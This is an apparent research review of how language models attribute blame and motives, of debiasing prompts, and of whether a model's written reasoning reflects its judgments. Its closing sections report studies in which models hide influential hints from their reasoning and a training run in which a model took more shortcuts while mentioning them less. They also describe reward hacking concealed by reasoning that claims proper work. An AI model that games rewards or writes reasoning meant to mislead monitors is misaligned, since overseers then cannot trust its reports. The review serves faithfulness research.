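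### One failure, two roles

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write 200 short records of tasks that went wrong, in areas such as coding, translation and customer service. Half involve a person and an agent, and half involve two agents, one giving directions and one carrying them out. They designed the records so that the blame is debatable. In one, an agent asks another to clean up a file with a lot of unused code, and the second agent deletes 12 lines and reports that it has finished. The request may have been too vague, or the second agent may have been wrong not to ask what to keep.

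Each tested model judged every record twice, once prompted as the agent that had done the work and once as a reviewer of another agent's work. Both times, it had to choose between an internal cause (the agent's own fault) and an external one (such as a vague request). The table shows four of the six models. There were 100 records of each kind, so the numbers are also percentages.

| Model and type of record | Blamed circumstances as actor, agent as reviewer | The reverse | Blamed the agent in both roles | Blamed circumstances in both roles |
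|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, person and agent | 5 | 1 | 94 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1, two agents | 23 | 3 | 42 | 32 |
| GPT-5, person and agent | 22 | 1 | 72 | 5 |
| GPT-5, two agents | 23 | 10 | 33 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, person and agent | 13 | 2 | 83 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, two agents | 31 | 8 | 31 | 30 |
| Qwen3-4B, person and agent | 29 | 4 | 51 | 16 |
| Qwen3-4B, two agents | 29 | 3 | 32 | 36 |

The first column of numbers is the actor-observer asymmetry. Some of it could be noise, since a model may change its answer at random, and Li and colleagues don't report how often a model did so when asked twice in the same role. But random changes would go both ways about equally, and these mostly go one way. Only GPT-5.1's 5 against 1 is small enough to plausibly be chance.

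That 5% doesn't show that GPT-5.1 is fair, because it blamed the agent in both roles 94% of the time, which left little room for its answers to differ between roles. On the two-agent records, where it spread the blame more evenly, its asymmetry was 23%. On their project page, Li and colleagues attribute the 94% to training on human ratings, but they didn't test this. The records may be part of the reason. The instructions for writing them called for a user who makes a normal request and leaves out something that seems obvious to a human. If the missing detail really is obvious, it is reasonable to blame the agent for overlooking it.

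*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a related leniency. Models judged an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in the conversation as their own earlier output, but simply telling a model that it was the author had little effect.

### A three-step prompt

Ambiguous records can expose inconsistency, but they can't show which answer is right. Li and colleagues tested remedies on tasks where they could check the cause. FinQA has questions about financial reports, and Spider has questions that a model answers by writing a database query. One program retrieves text or tables, and a model answers from that material. If the material lacks something the answer needs, the cause is external. If the material is complete but the answer is wrong, the cause is internal. A third label covers correct answers.

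One remedy uses opposing roles. The prompt casts the model as either a defensive executor or a critical reviewer and asks for a diagnosis. Another has the model work through three steps, which Li and colleagues base on the philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte's idea of thesis, antithesis and synthesis:

1. The model writes the explanation that its role suggests. An executor might write that the retrieved text doesn't contain the figure it needs.
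2. It goes back to the question and the retrieved text to see whether that explanation holds up.
3. It resolves any conflict between the two, names a cause and chooses what to do next: search for more material, revise the answer or confirm it.

Suppose the executor gives the wrong answer when asked how much a company's revenue grew from 2017 to 2018. It first attributes the error to retrieval, then checks the table. If the table has figures for both years, the mistake must be its own, so it redoes the calculation. If the 2017 figure is missing, it keeps its first explanation and searches for the figure. The second step can therefore confirm or overturn the first explanation, unlike an instruction to argue the opposite whatever the evidence.

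The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters. "Correct" is the percentage of cases in which the model named the true cause.

| Method | FinQA, correct | FinQA, asymmetry | Spider, correct | Spider, asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis without opposing roles | 51.2 | not measured | 33.0 | not measured |
| Opposing roles | 50.0 | 22.7 | 35.4 | 22.2 |
| Three-step prompt | 57.6 | 14.1 | 45.8 | 15.6 |
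| Training on the three steps | 71.2 | 5.4 | 61.4 | 10.2 |

The score depends on naming a cause that the researchers had checked, so the three-step prompt improved the model's judgment, not just its wording. The model also answered the original questions better. For example, its FinQA score rose from 62.5 with opposing roles to 67.3 with the three steps.

Opposing roles alone had little effect on accuracy, changing it by between −0.9 and +7.9 percentage points across three larger models. Li and colleagues take the high asymmetry under opposing roles, 22.7%, as a sign that adding a second perspective can entrench the conflict. But the prompt casts the model as a defensive executor, so a model that blames the retrieval is partly following instructions, and the 22.7% reflects this as well as bias.

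The Spider scores are also less impressive than they look. The original answer was correct in 672 of the 1,034 Spider test cases, so always answering "correct" would score 65.0%, more than the trained model. If the published accuracy covers only failed cases, always blaming the model's reasoning would score 76.8%. The FinQA results are stronger. If accuracy covers every FinQA case, always answering "correct" would score 34% and always blaming the reasoning would score 42%, and both the three-step prompt and the trained model beat those scores. If it covers only failed cases, always blaming the reasoning would score 64%, which the trained model beats but the three-step prompt does not. So the prompt made a small model better at diagnosis, but still not good at it.

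### What the training added

To train Qwen3-4B, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write two worked examples for each question, one starting from the perspective of a defensive executor and the other from that of a critical reviewer. They gave GPT-5.1 the true cause, and both examples had to reach it. Qwen3-4B was first trained to imitate these examples. It then generated its own responses and was rewarded for using the format, naming the true cause and answering the question correctly.

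Removing the reward for naming the true cause raised the asymmetry from 5.4% to 16.8% on FinQA and from 10.2% to 27.2% on Spider, even though training still rewarded the three-step format. On Spider, a model that only imitated the examples did nearly as well as the fully trained one (61.2% correct, with an asymmetry of 10.6%), so most of the benefit there came from examples that reached the correct conclusion.

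Some of the training carried over to unfamiliar cases. After training on FinQA alone, the model showed the asymmetry in 11 of the 100 ambiguous two-agent records, down from 29. The model became more consistent, but these records can't measure accuracy because they have no right answer.

The worked examples are a poor guide to how a model reasons. GPT-5.1 wrote them under instructions to hide its knowledge of the true cause and write as though it had just noticed the problem. A trained model that writes "Wait, let me check" may only be copying that style, so its scores are better evidence than its prose.

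### Adding a reviewer to a negotiation

Li and colleagues also tried the methods in a simulated sale. Qwen3-4B sold items that cost it $50 each, aiming for at least $65, and the larger QwQ-32B played a tough buyer. Between rounds, the seller could do nothing, reflect alone, discuss the last round with a reviewer, or use the three steps.

| Between rounds | Total profit | Average profit per item | Average turns per item |
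|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $157 | $1.96 | 4.21 |
| Reflection alone | $164 | $2.05 | 5.08 |
| Discussion with a reviewer | $135 | $1.69 | 5.16 |
| Three steps | $168 | $2.10 | 4.81 |

Adding a reviewer lowered profit, and Li and colleagues suggest that the disagreement made the seller indecisive. The turn counts are weak support for this explanation, because a seller that reflected alone took almost as long and earned more. The differences in profit are also tiny. The totals imply about 80 items, so the three-step method earned 14 cents more per item than doing nothing, and every method fell far short of the $15 target. Without margins of error, these results are weak evidence for or against any method. Profit also doesn't show whether the seller correctly understood why a round had gone badly.

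### Does forced opposition over-correct?

Li and colleagues reject two simpler methods before introducing their own. They write that telling agents to "be objective" typically produces defensive justifications, and that forcing them to take opposing views leads to over-correction and groundless self-blame. They give no data for the first claim, since none of their experiments includes a "be objective" prompt. Khullar and colleagues tried the wording "objectively judge this" and found that it made little difference, but the model wasn't judging its own earlier output, so there was less leniency to correct.

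The evidence for the second claim is incomplete. The asymmetry Li and colleagues report under opposing roles is an executor blaming circumstances, the reverse of self-blame. Their other figures could include some self-blame. On FinQA, the model GLM-4.6 changed its diagnosis with its role in 52.7% of cases, but only 24.8% were the usual asymmetry. The rest could include executors taking the blame for missing material, or changes to and from the "correct" label. Li and colleagues could settle this by counting how often an executor blamed itself when the retrieval had failed.

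The evidence of over-correction is better for factual questions. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed them a fictional second model's answer and stated accuracy. Bayes' rule uses that accuracy to determine how much the first model's confidence should change. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, while supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far.

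When the model started out less than 77% confident, it usually changed its answer after an adviser disagreed, even if the adviser was only 50% accurate. On a two-way choice, that is no better than a coin toss.

Leaving the first answer visible introduced the opposite problem. The model became more confident just from seeing its own answer, and across all types of advice it changed its answer 13% of the time instead of 33%. A prompt that makes a model explain the accountant's signature and then argue against its explanation could trigger both effects. The model might stick with its explanation too firmly or abandon it too easily, and nobody has measured which effect would be stronger. A counterargument that the model writes itself may also carry less weight than advice from another source.

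### Seeking counterexamples and comparing cases

The most encouraging results concern confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. A model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, then repeatedly guesses the rule, proposes three more numbers and learns whether they fit. Someone who sees 2-4-6 and suspects "even numbers going up by two" might test only sequences like 8-10-12. All of them would fit, even if the real rule was "any increasing numbers".

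One of the prompts Jhaveri and colleagues tested told the model to pick a property of its last test and try numbers with the opposite property. Another told it to look for two rules at once, one for the sequences that fit and one for those that don't. They report that such prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%, but their individual scores show that this average covers only the six setups in which the model reasoned before answering. In the five without such reasoning, the first prompt raised success from about 19% to 25%, and the second lowered it to about 13%.

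In this puzzle, considering the opposite produces new evidence because the model is told whether its opposite example fits the rule. A model that argues the other side about the accountant gets no such feedback.

In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) studied economic choices, including one experiment that tested something close to dispositional over-attribution. They told models that two invented currencies had equal value, and that people had preferred, for example, 28 units of one to 26 of the other. Anyone would take the larger sum, so the choice doesn't show which currency people like. ChatGPT-4o nevertheless inferred a preference for the chosen currency in every run. The prompt encouraged this mistake by adding that people "tend to treat them differently", but the model still inferred a lasting preference from a choice that the circumstances fully explained.

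They also tried a remedy called joint evaluation, in which the model considers several related decisions together. ChatGPT-4o had been copying the attitude to losses that its prompt attributed to people. When it answered six bets at once instead of one at a time, it copied that attitude only for the bet with equal gains and losses, where doing so lost no money on average. This was a brief follow-up on loss aversion, so it doesn't show whether joint evaluation would correct the mistaken inference about currencies.

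The same method would be easy to try on the accountant. A researcher could ask a model, in one prompt, how likely she is to mislead for gain if she signed freely, and how likely if she signed under threat. Including both versions would make the threat hard to ignore, but it would also hint that the two answers should differ. The model might then lower the second estimate without a good basis for how much to lower it.

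### Asking for more estimates or more criticism

Asking for several answers is a weaker form of the same idea, because it prompts the model to consider alternatives without arguing for any of them. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, compared single probability estimates with sets of five weighted ones. Of 45 planned tests, only one showed an effect clearly larger than the threshold set in advance, and that effect was harmful. In that test, the prompt told gpt-oss-120b that something had happened and then asked how likely it was. Asking for five estimates moved its answers about 10 percentage points further from certainty, while the same request moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's answers about 4 points closer.

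In a later experiment, Jhang found that asking for weights raised the average error on probability problems by 2.75 percentage points, while using the weights to combine the estimates barely changed the error. A small pilot suggests that focusing the prompt on updating a starting probability works better. On four story problems, GPT-4o-mini's average error was 10.9 points when it gave a single estimate, 19.3 when it gave five, and 6.4 with the updating prompt. Four problems are too few to establish much, but the accountant's case requires a similar calculation.

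Other prompts ask the model to criticize its answer. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o that question after it had matched words about home to "Sara" and words about careers to "John". The reply attributed the matches to gender stereotypes and offered to revise the list. Replies on other topics contained similar admissions. Hills presents these as demonstrations and doesn't score the revised answers, so they show a change in the model's explanations but not in its judgment. A fair test would also ask the question after correct answers, because a model that replies "Yes, I could be wrong" every time gives no information about which answers are wrong.

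Criticism works better when it has a definite target. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tested models that grade other models' answers for biases such as favoring longer answers. When Gemma 4 26B checked its own verdict for that bias and then judged again, its accuracy rose from 76.4% to 91.6%. In Yu and colleagues' tests on blame, however, a general search for missed facts did no better than answering directly. A model can easily see how long an answer is and tell whether that might have affected its verdict, but it can't as easily check whether it gave the threat to the accountant the right weight.

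### Why a counterargument isn't evidence

A capable model can write a plausible case for almost any explanation of the accountant's signature, including greed, whether or not she was greedy. The estimate should therefore stay at 27% unless the argument includes a relevant fact that the first answer left out.

Research on debates between models leads to the same conclusion. In these debates, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. *Debate or Vote* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about how models update their beliefs, a round of debate doesn't change their expected belief in the correct answer. Individual models may change their answers, but shifts toward and away from the correct answer cancel out on average. Most of the benefit of debate comes from taking a majority vote of the models' answers.

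Debate can do better than this if something in it favors the truth. In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analyze cases where a minority of models propose the right answer. Debate recovers that answer only if the evidence for it outweighs the wrong answer's advantage in popularity. For debate to help overall, these gains must also exceed the losses from cases where it overturns a correct majority answer. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) shows mathematically that training can help by making a model's criticism agree with the truth. Li and colleagues' reward for naming the true cause works in much the same way.

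### From failed agents to human motives

In FinQA, the evidence is a table, and a model can check whether the table contains the 2017 figure. But rereading the accountant's story won't show how many honest people would have given in. The three-step prompt should therefore help more when a model has overlooked a constraint than when it has misjudged one.

Li and colleagues' labels would also be unsafe to copy. The researchers label a failure external whenever the retrieved material is incomplete, however badly the model reasoned about what it had. That makes sense for a question nobody could have answered. Applied to people, the same rule would attribute every signature made under threat to the threat, even if the accountant had proposed the false figures herself. A model trained on such labels would learn to over-correct by blaming the situation too often.

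The two cases also differ in what counts as internal. A calculation error shows that an agent reasoned badly on one occasion, but it isn't a wish and needn't reflect anything lasting. Two explanations of a failed calculation can compete without referring to what the agent wanted, whereas the dispute about the accountant is mainly about what she wanted.

The role results bear on the actor's-view prompt, which asks a model to imagine being the accountant. On the two-agent records, GPT-5.1 blamed circumstances 55 times as the actor and 35 times as the reviewer, though the facts were identical. The prompt might likewise make a model more lenient without improving its understanding of the threat. A researcher could check by adding the actor's view to a story in which nobody threatened the accountant. If the model became just as lenient there, the role would be causing the leniency.

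A consider-the-opposite prompt for motives should keep the step that checks the evidence. It could tell the model to state its first explanation, look for facts in the story that this explanation can't easily account for, and keep its answer if it finds none. In the basic story, a model that began with "she was greedy" would have to consider that the threat makes her signature likely even without greed. In the version where she proposed the false figures herself, "she was afraid" would not easily explain why she made the proposal a week before anyone threatened her.

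## How can a changed judgment be told from a changed explanation?

A model told to describe the pressures on the accountant will usually do so. Its answers will then contain more phrases such as "under threat" or "had little choice", whether or not its rating of her greed has changed, so counting those phrases mainly measures whether the model followed the instruction.

Liu and Ren (2026), in *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, faced a similar problem when they studied whether models give their own opinion when asked for it. They asked eight models 104 questions in several wordings, including one that asked what experts generally hold and one that asked for the model's personal position. Their simplest measure counts phrases like "I think" against phrases like "research shows". They call it "easy to game", because a model can add "I think" to any sentence. A deeper measure has two other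 models label each sentence as reporting something or taking a position, and counts a sentence only when the labels agree.

When the wording changed from expert opinion to personal position, the phrase count, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.57 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The share of sentences that took a position rose by 0.38 for Flash-Lite but only 0.09 for Pro. The two measures mostly rose together across all eight models, so counting phrases has some value, but it would have greatly overstated how much Pro's answers changed.

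Even the deeper measure is based only on prose, so it can't show whether a model has changed its judgment of the accountant. A model could write a page about the threat and still rate her greed at 60 out of 100. But Liu and Ren's choice to score the difference between two conditions, rather than the level in one, would work well here too. Under that scoring, a model that writes "I think" in every answer gets no credit for it.

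### When explanations and choices part ways

Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, measured both the models' wording and their choices. They gave eight models a research question and ten papers, and asked for the best paper and a reason. They then swapped the author details, venues and citation counts between prestigious and obscure papers, leaving titles and abstracts unchanged. A model that chose by content should have chosen the same paper after the swap.

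| Instruction | Explanations that mention prestige | Choices that changed after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend the best paper | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| Mild: don't consider fame or citations | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Strong: ignore all prestige, judge only the abstract | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The mild instruction more than halved mentions of prestige but reduced changed choices by only about 5%. In three commercial models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6), changed choices became more common, by 3.9 percentage points across the three combined. Someone who read only the explanations would have concluded that the instruction mostly worked.

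Changed choices are a noisy measure of attraction to prestige, though. The models ran at their default settings, which can produce different answers to the same question, and only 41% of the changes after the swap went to a paper with more prestige. In another version of the experiment, which gave a single middling paper inflated credentials, 68% of the changes favored the more prestigious paper. Even the strong instruction only reduced the rate of changed choices from 21.8% to 21.0% in that version. These results concern academic papers, not people's motives, but they show that a prompt can change a model's stated reasons far more than its choices.

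### A test for motives

The same separation is possible for the accountant, in five steps:

1. Write many short stories about questionable acts, each in a free version and a constrained version that differ only in the constraint.
2. Put a debiasing prompt before some copies of each story, a neutral prompt of equal length before others, and a reversed prompt before the rest.
3. Ask for a rating of the bad motive from 0 to 100, and ask for an explanation in a separate conversation.
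4. In further conversations, ask what the person would do once the constraint was gone, and what should happen to them.
5. For each prompt, compare the answers to the free and constrained versions.

Two extra versions of each story would catch models that rely on shortcuts. In one, the manager's threat is in a letter that the accountant hasn't opened, so the model should rate her the same as in the version where she acts freely. A model that lowers its rating whenever a story contains a threat would fail this test. In the other, she signs under threat but had proposed the false figures herself a week earlier. A model that over-corrects for the threat would rate her about the same as an accountant who only gave in.

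The stories should be new and shouldn't name the bias. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) reran Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which a participant hears several people give the same plainly wrong answer about the length of a line. The model gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group when the prompt described a routine task. When the prompt named the experiment, the model went along 83.3% of the time, and in some answers it gave the correct length and then overrode it. With made-up strings of symbols in place of the lines, it went along 39.2% of the time. Two Llama models hardly changed their answers in any version.

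A model that recognizes the term "fundamental attribution error" could give the textbook answer when a prompt mentions it. The warning prompt has to describe the mistake to work, so its results will always be harder to interpret than a checklist's.

### Why there should be separate conversations

A model that has just written a sympathetic paragraph about the accountant may adjust its rating to match, and a model that gives the rating first can likewise write an explanation to fit it. Asking for the rating and the explanation in separate conversations prevents both. Wu and Dreher collected ratings without prose, so no written explanation could influence them, but the ratings were all given in one response and could still influence each other.

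Checklists and step-by-step prompts work (if they work) by making the model write something before it answers, so forbidding all writing would disable them. A researcher can instead let the model write whatever the prompt asks for, copy the conversation at that point, and ask each copy a different question. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, branched conversations in this way and found that the conclusions they inferred from a model's answers shifted as it reasoned, so the point at which the conversation is copied matters. This test can't show whether the written reasoning determines the rating.

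Predictions and consequences need their own questions because a model can answer one question correctly and the next one incorrectly. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on stories with three two-option questions each, where guessing would score 50%. The model identified what a character knew or believed 99.4% of the time, but it correctly predicted what the character would do only 28.9% of the time and correctly judged whether the behavior made sense only 26.2% of the time. A comparable mistake would be to recognize that the accountant hadn't opened the letter but still predict that she would act on the threat.

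Helping the model with one question didn't always help it with the others. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised its score on predicting behavior to 63.2%. Worked examples raised that score to 66.0%, but lowered the score for judging behavior to 14.0%. *SimpleToM* (2024), the paper that introduced these stories, reported the same weakness in larger models. Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o all identified mental states more than 95% of the time, yet judged the behavior correctly in only 10% to 25% of cases. Newer models may do better.

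For the accountant, the prediction question could be: "Her manager leaves, and the new one never threatens anybody. How likely is she to sign another misleading report?" The consequence could be a suspension from her profession, but a shorter suspension needn't mean the model infers less greed. As Yu and colleagues point out, mitigating facts can reduce blame even when responsibility remains. Adding a decision that depends mainly on her disposition would help, such as whether to let her prepare next year's accounts unsupervised.

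### Neutral and reversed prompts

Any extra text can shift a model's answers, so a neutral prompt is a better baseline than no prompt. An example is "Please read the whole story carefully before you answer the question below it." If the ratings change as much with this prompt as with the debiasing one, the advice in the debiasing prompt didn't cause the change.

Reversing the debiasing prompt helps check whether the model is simply complying with it. If the original is "Before you answer, weigh the circumstances she was in", the reverse is "Before you answer, weigh the character she has shown". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs like this for several biases. In their social bias pair, one prompt stated that demographic information often gives useful cues about people's behavior, and the other that it doesn't reliably predict what individuals do.

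Apart from the signature, the basic story contains no evidence about the accountant's character, so a model that relies on the evidence should barely change its ratings when the reversed prompt mentions character. If "weigh the circumstances" lowers every rating by 20 points and "weigh the character" raises every rating by 20, the ratings are following the prompt's emphasis, regardless of what happened in the story.

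A model that obeys "weigh the circumstances" by working out how the threat affected her has done what the prompt was for. Compliance is a problem when the rating moves just as far in stories with nothing to weigh, so the free version and the unopened letter are important checks.

Another check is to tell the model to disregard the framing. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) used this check after the wording of a tool's description lowered models' ratings of how aversive a task was. In Gemini and Grok, the effect persisted when the models were told to treat that wording as cosmetic, so obedience was an unlikely explanation. For the accountant, a researcher could follow the debiasing prompt with "Ignore the advice above and give your own estimate." If the rating returned to its earlier level, that would suggest the model had only been complying with the debiasing prompt,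 although it might also be obeying the new instruction.

### Three invented prompts compared

All the numbers in this example are invented. The ratings are averages over many stories and measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how strongly the model attributes a bad motive to the person. The last column covers only stories that contain a threat.

| Prompt | Rating, free act | Rating, threatened act | Gap | Explanations that mention the threat |
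|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or neutral | 65 | 60 | 5 | 40% |
| A | 45 | 40 | 5 | 90% |
| B | 65 | 30 | 35 | 90% |
| C | 65 | 60 | 5 | 90% |

The explanations don't distinguish the three debiasing prompts. The ratings of the threatened act alone would show that C fails, but A would seem to succeed because it lowers that rating by 20 points. Only the ratings of the free act show that A has made the model equally lenient toward people who weren't threatened.

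A formula called the difference in differences captures this. If F is the average rating of the free act and T that of the threatened act, a prompt's effect is

D = (F with the prompt − T with the prompt) − (F with the neutral prompt − T with the neutral prompt)

- Prompt A: (45 − 40) − (65 − 60) = 0
- Prompt B: (65 − 30) − (65 − 60) = 30
- Prompt C: (65 − 60) − (65 − 60) = 0

So only B makes the model better at telling a free act from a forced one. A and C both score zero, and you have to look at the ratings to see that A changed the model's judgment of everyone while C changed only the wording. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) used the same kind of calculation, with a neutral message as the baseline, to measure how a user's biased remarks affect eight models.

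A larger D isn't always better. A prompt that gave 65 and 5 would score 55, well above B, but it would probably over-correct by the Bayesian standard, since a signature given under threat is still evidence, though weak. The story in which the accountant proposed the false figures would help identify such a prompt.

D also combines the random error of four averages. With 100 stories, and ratings that typically vary by 20 points around each average, D would be uncertain by about 8 points either way if the four sets of ratings varied independently. A test with that much uncertainty could detect the effect of prompt B but not a true effect of 5 points. Ratings near the ends of the scale also leave little room for a difference, and two ratings at the maximum can't differ at all. In Wu and Dreher's study, 45% to 71% of responses, depending on the model, gave the maximum on all three statements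 about the physician's sense of duty.

### A real prompt A

No published study appears to have run the whole test on people's motives. The closest match to the comparison of free and threatened acts is a study of stereotypes, *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025). It used questions like the one about which of two friends was rude. In half of them the story leaves the answer open, so "unknown" is correct, and in the other half the story gives the answer, so "unknown" is wrong. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, answered "unknown".

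| Debiasing prompt | Story leaves it open | Story settles it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.62% | 7.08% | 71.54 |
| Step-by-step reasoning about bias | 97.96% | 26.83% | 71.13 |
| Short added phrase about bias | 93.24% | 44.49% | 48.75 |

The step-by-step prompt raised "unknown" answers by 19 points where "unknown" was right and by 20 where it was wrong, almost exactly like the invented prompt A. The short phrase did worse, with a difference in differences of about −23 points, which means the model became less sensitive to the story's content. Both prompts look like clear improvements if only the open questions are counted.

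*Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (2025) found something similar with Japanese questions. When debiasing prompts reduced social bias, models also tended to make more mistakes on questions about cultural common knowledge, while their general common sense hardly changed.

Yang and colleagues also asked the questions without offering "unknown" as an option. With the short phrase in the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 87.76% of the settled questions correctly, up from 52.65% when "unknown" was offered. The phrase had mostly made the model less likely to commit to an answer, as accountability did for the students in Corneille and colleagues' experiment.

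*Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer questions about their preferences with "equal preference" or "depends", and the share of these neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%. Forcing a choice would have turned them all into apparent preferences. In the accountant example, a researcher should therefore ask in one conversation whether the story gives enough information to judge her motive, and in another ask for a number regardless. A prompt that affects only the first answer has made the model more cautious without changing its estimate.

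### Does a model have a judgment to change?

A skeptic could object that this whole test relies on a false distinction between judgment and wording. The model wrote both the rating of 60 and the paragraph about the threat, so why should only the rating count as its judgment? If a model has no opinion of the accountant apart from what it outputs, then prompt C changed one output and not the other, and there is nothing more to discover.

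The objection is correct that a single rating has no special authority, but the test doesn't require the model to hold a hidden judgment. It checks whether the model's ratings, predictions and recommended decisions change consistently with one another, which people who use the model depend on. An employer who reads that the accountant probably isn't greedy will expect the same model to predict honest work under an honest manager. If it doesn't, the low greed rating is no use to the employer, whatever is happening inside the model.

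Smolin and Wilder tested this kind of consistency directly. They started from the philosophical view that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well by assuming it holds that belief and acts rationally. For each case, they asked a model 16 questions about the same unknown fact, including probabilities, rating scales, yes-or-no decisions and bets. They then used some of the answers to estimate the model's apparent degree of belief as a single number between 0 and 1, and used that number to predict the other answers.

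One of their settings is a social judgment in the game Werewolf, where one player is secretly the werewolf and the others try to find out who it is. The model read a transcript from one player's point of view, estimated whether another player was the werewolf, and decided whether it would vote to eliminate that player. The vote is a consequence, like the accountant's suspension.

For the most capable models, the single number correctly ordered between 80% and 95% of pairs of answers, compared with 50% by chance, in this setting and two others (medical screening and predicting the results of experiments). Allowing a second hidden number for each case brought no detectable improvement. Such a model's rating of the accountant therefore probably gives some indication of what it would predict and recommend. Stated probabilities were also among the better measures of the hidden number, which is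 a good reason to ask the model for a probability.

This answers the objection only for some models and some questions. Whether a player is the werewolf has a definite answer, but "greedy" is vague, and a model might apply it differently in a rating than in a decision. Smolin and Wilder also didn't test debiasing prompts, which could break the link between answers that normally agree. A model that overrates the accountant's greed in every format would still pass, because the test measures consistency rather than accuracy.

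Weaker models were much less predictable, and the objection is stronger for them. If a debiasing prompt lowers a small model's rating of the accountant but leaves its prediction and recommended suspension unchanged, there is no single fact about how the prompt affected the model's judgment. A researcher should report the effect on each question separately, and anyone using the prompt should check the result for the kind of answer they intend to act on.

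## Does the written reasoning, or something inside the model, determine the answer?

Suppose a circumstances-first prompt passes the test in the previous section. The model writes a paragraph about the manager's threat, and its rating of the accountant's greed falls in the version of the story where she is threatened but not in the version where she acts freely. The paragraph may not be the reason for the lower rating. The model might have given the same rating without writing it, in which case a reader can't learn from the paragraph how the model judged her.

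Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. Researchers test it by changing the prompt or the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes, and some also examine the model's internal activity. No published experiment appears to have used either method to study how models judge people's motives. The closest evidence about internal activity concerns responsibility and blame, and most of the evidence about written reasoning comes from ordinary test questions.

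### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue. In one version, (A) was the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt. This made models more likely to choose (A) on the next question, and their step-by-step reasoning supported that answer without mentioning the pattern.

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested six kinds of hint on newer models trained to reason before answering. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the models often did this less than 20% of the time.

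Something similar could happen with the accountant if a user added, "I've always found her greedy," before asking for a rating. The model might raise its rating and cite only her signature as the reason. If the prompt also told it to list the circumstances, it could list the threat correctly while the user's remark still determined the rating.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a more charitable interpretation of these results from Zaman and Srivastava, who argue that reasoning may omit a hint because it is incomplete, not because it is unfaithful. A model has limited room to write, and nobody lists everything that influenced a decision. This is a fair defense, but it doesn't help someone checking for bias, because the reasoning may have omitted the very influence that biased the answer.

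### What happened when training penalized the wording

A result from Google shows how far wording and behavior can separate. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures:

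- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Someone who monitored only the penalized model's vocabulary would have thought it was cheating less, when it was probably cheating more. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to illustrate why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

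This result came from training rather than prompting, so it doesn't show what a debiasing prompt would do. But it suggests a risk in training a model to explain people's behavior more charitably. If developers penalized words like "greedy", the model could stop using them in its reasoning while its ratings stayed as harsh as before.

Training can have a similar effect even when nobody penalizes talk of shortcuts. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a model trained with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's outputs. The model still learned to take shortcuts, while its reasoning described solving the problem properly.

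Prompts can also shape what a model writes in its reasoning, and some models follow such instructions better than others. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well a model can control its chain-of-thought. A model that is good at this could obey "describe her situation without mentioning her character" throughout its reasoning, regardless of what determined its rating, so its compliance would be poor evidence that the prompt had worked.

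### Does changing the reasoning change the answer?

Written reasoning may still affect the answer. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting a model's reasoning off early or removing steps, then asking for the answer. If the answer stays the same when half of the reasoning is gone, it didn't depend on that half. For the accountant, a researcher could keep only the first sentence of the model's reasoning and ask for the rating at once.

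*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which each step of the reasoning has to affect the answer. If replacing a statement with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, the statement was irrelevant. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* describes a related method, which inserts errors into the reasoning and measures their effect on what the model writes next.

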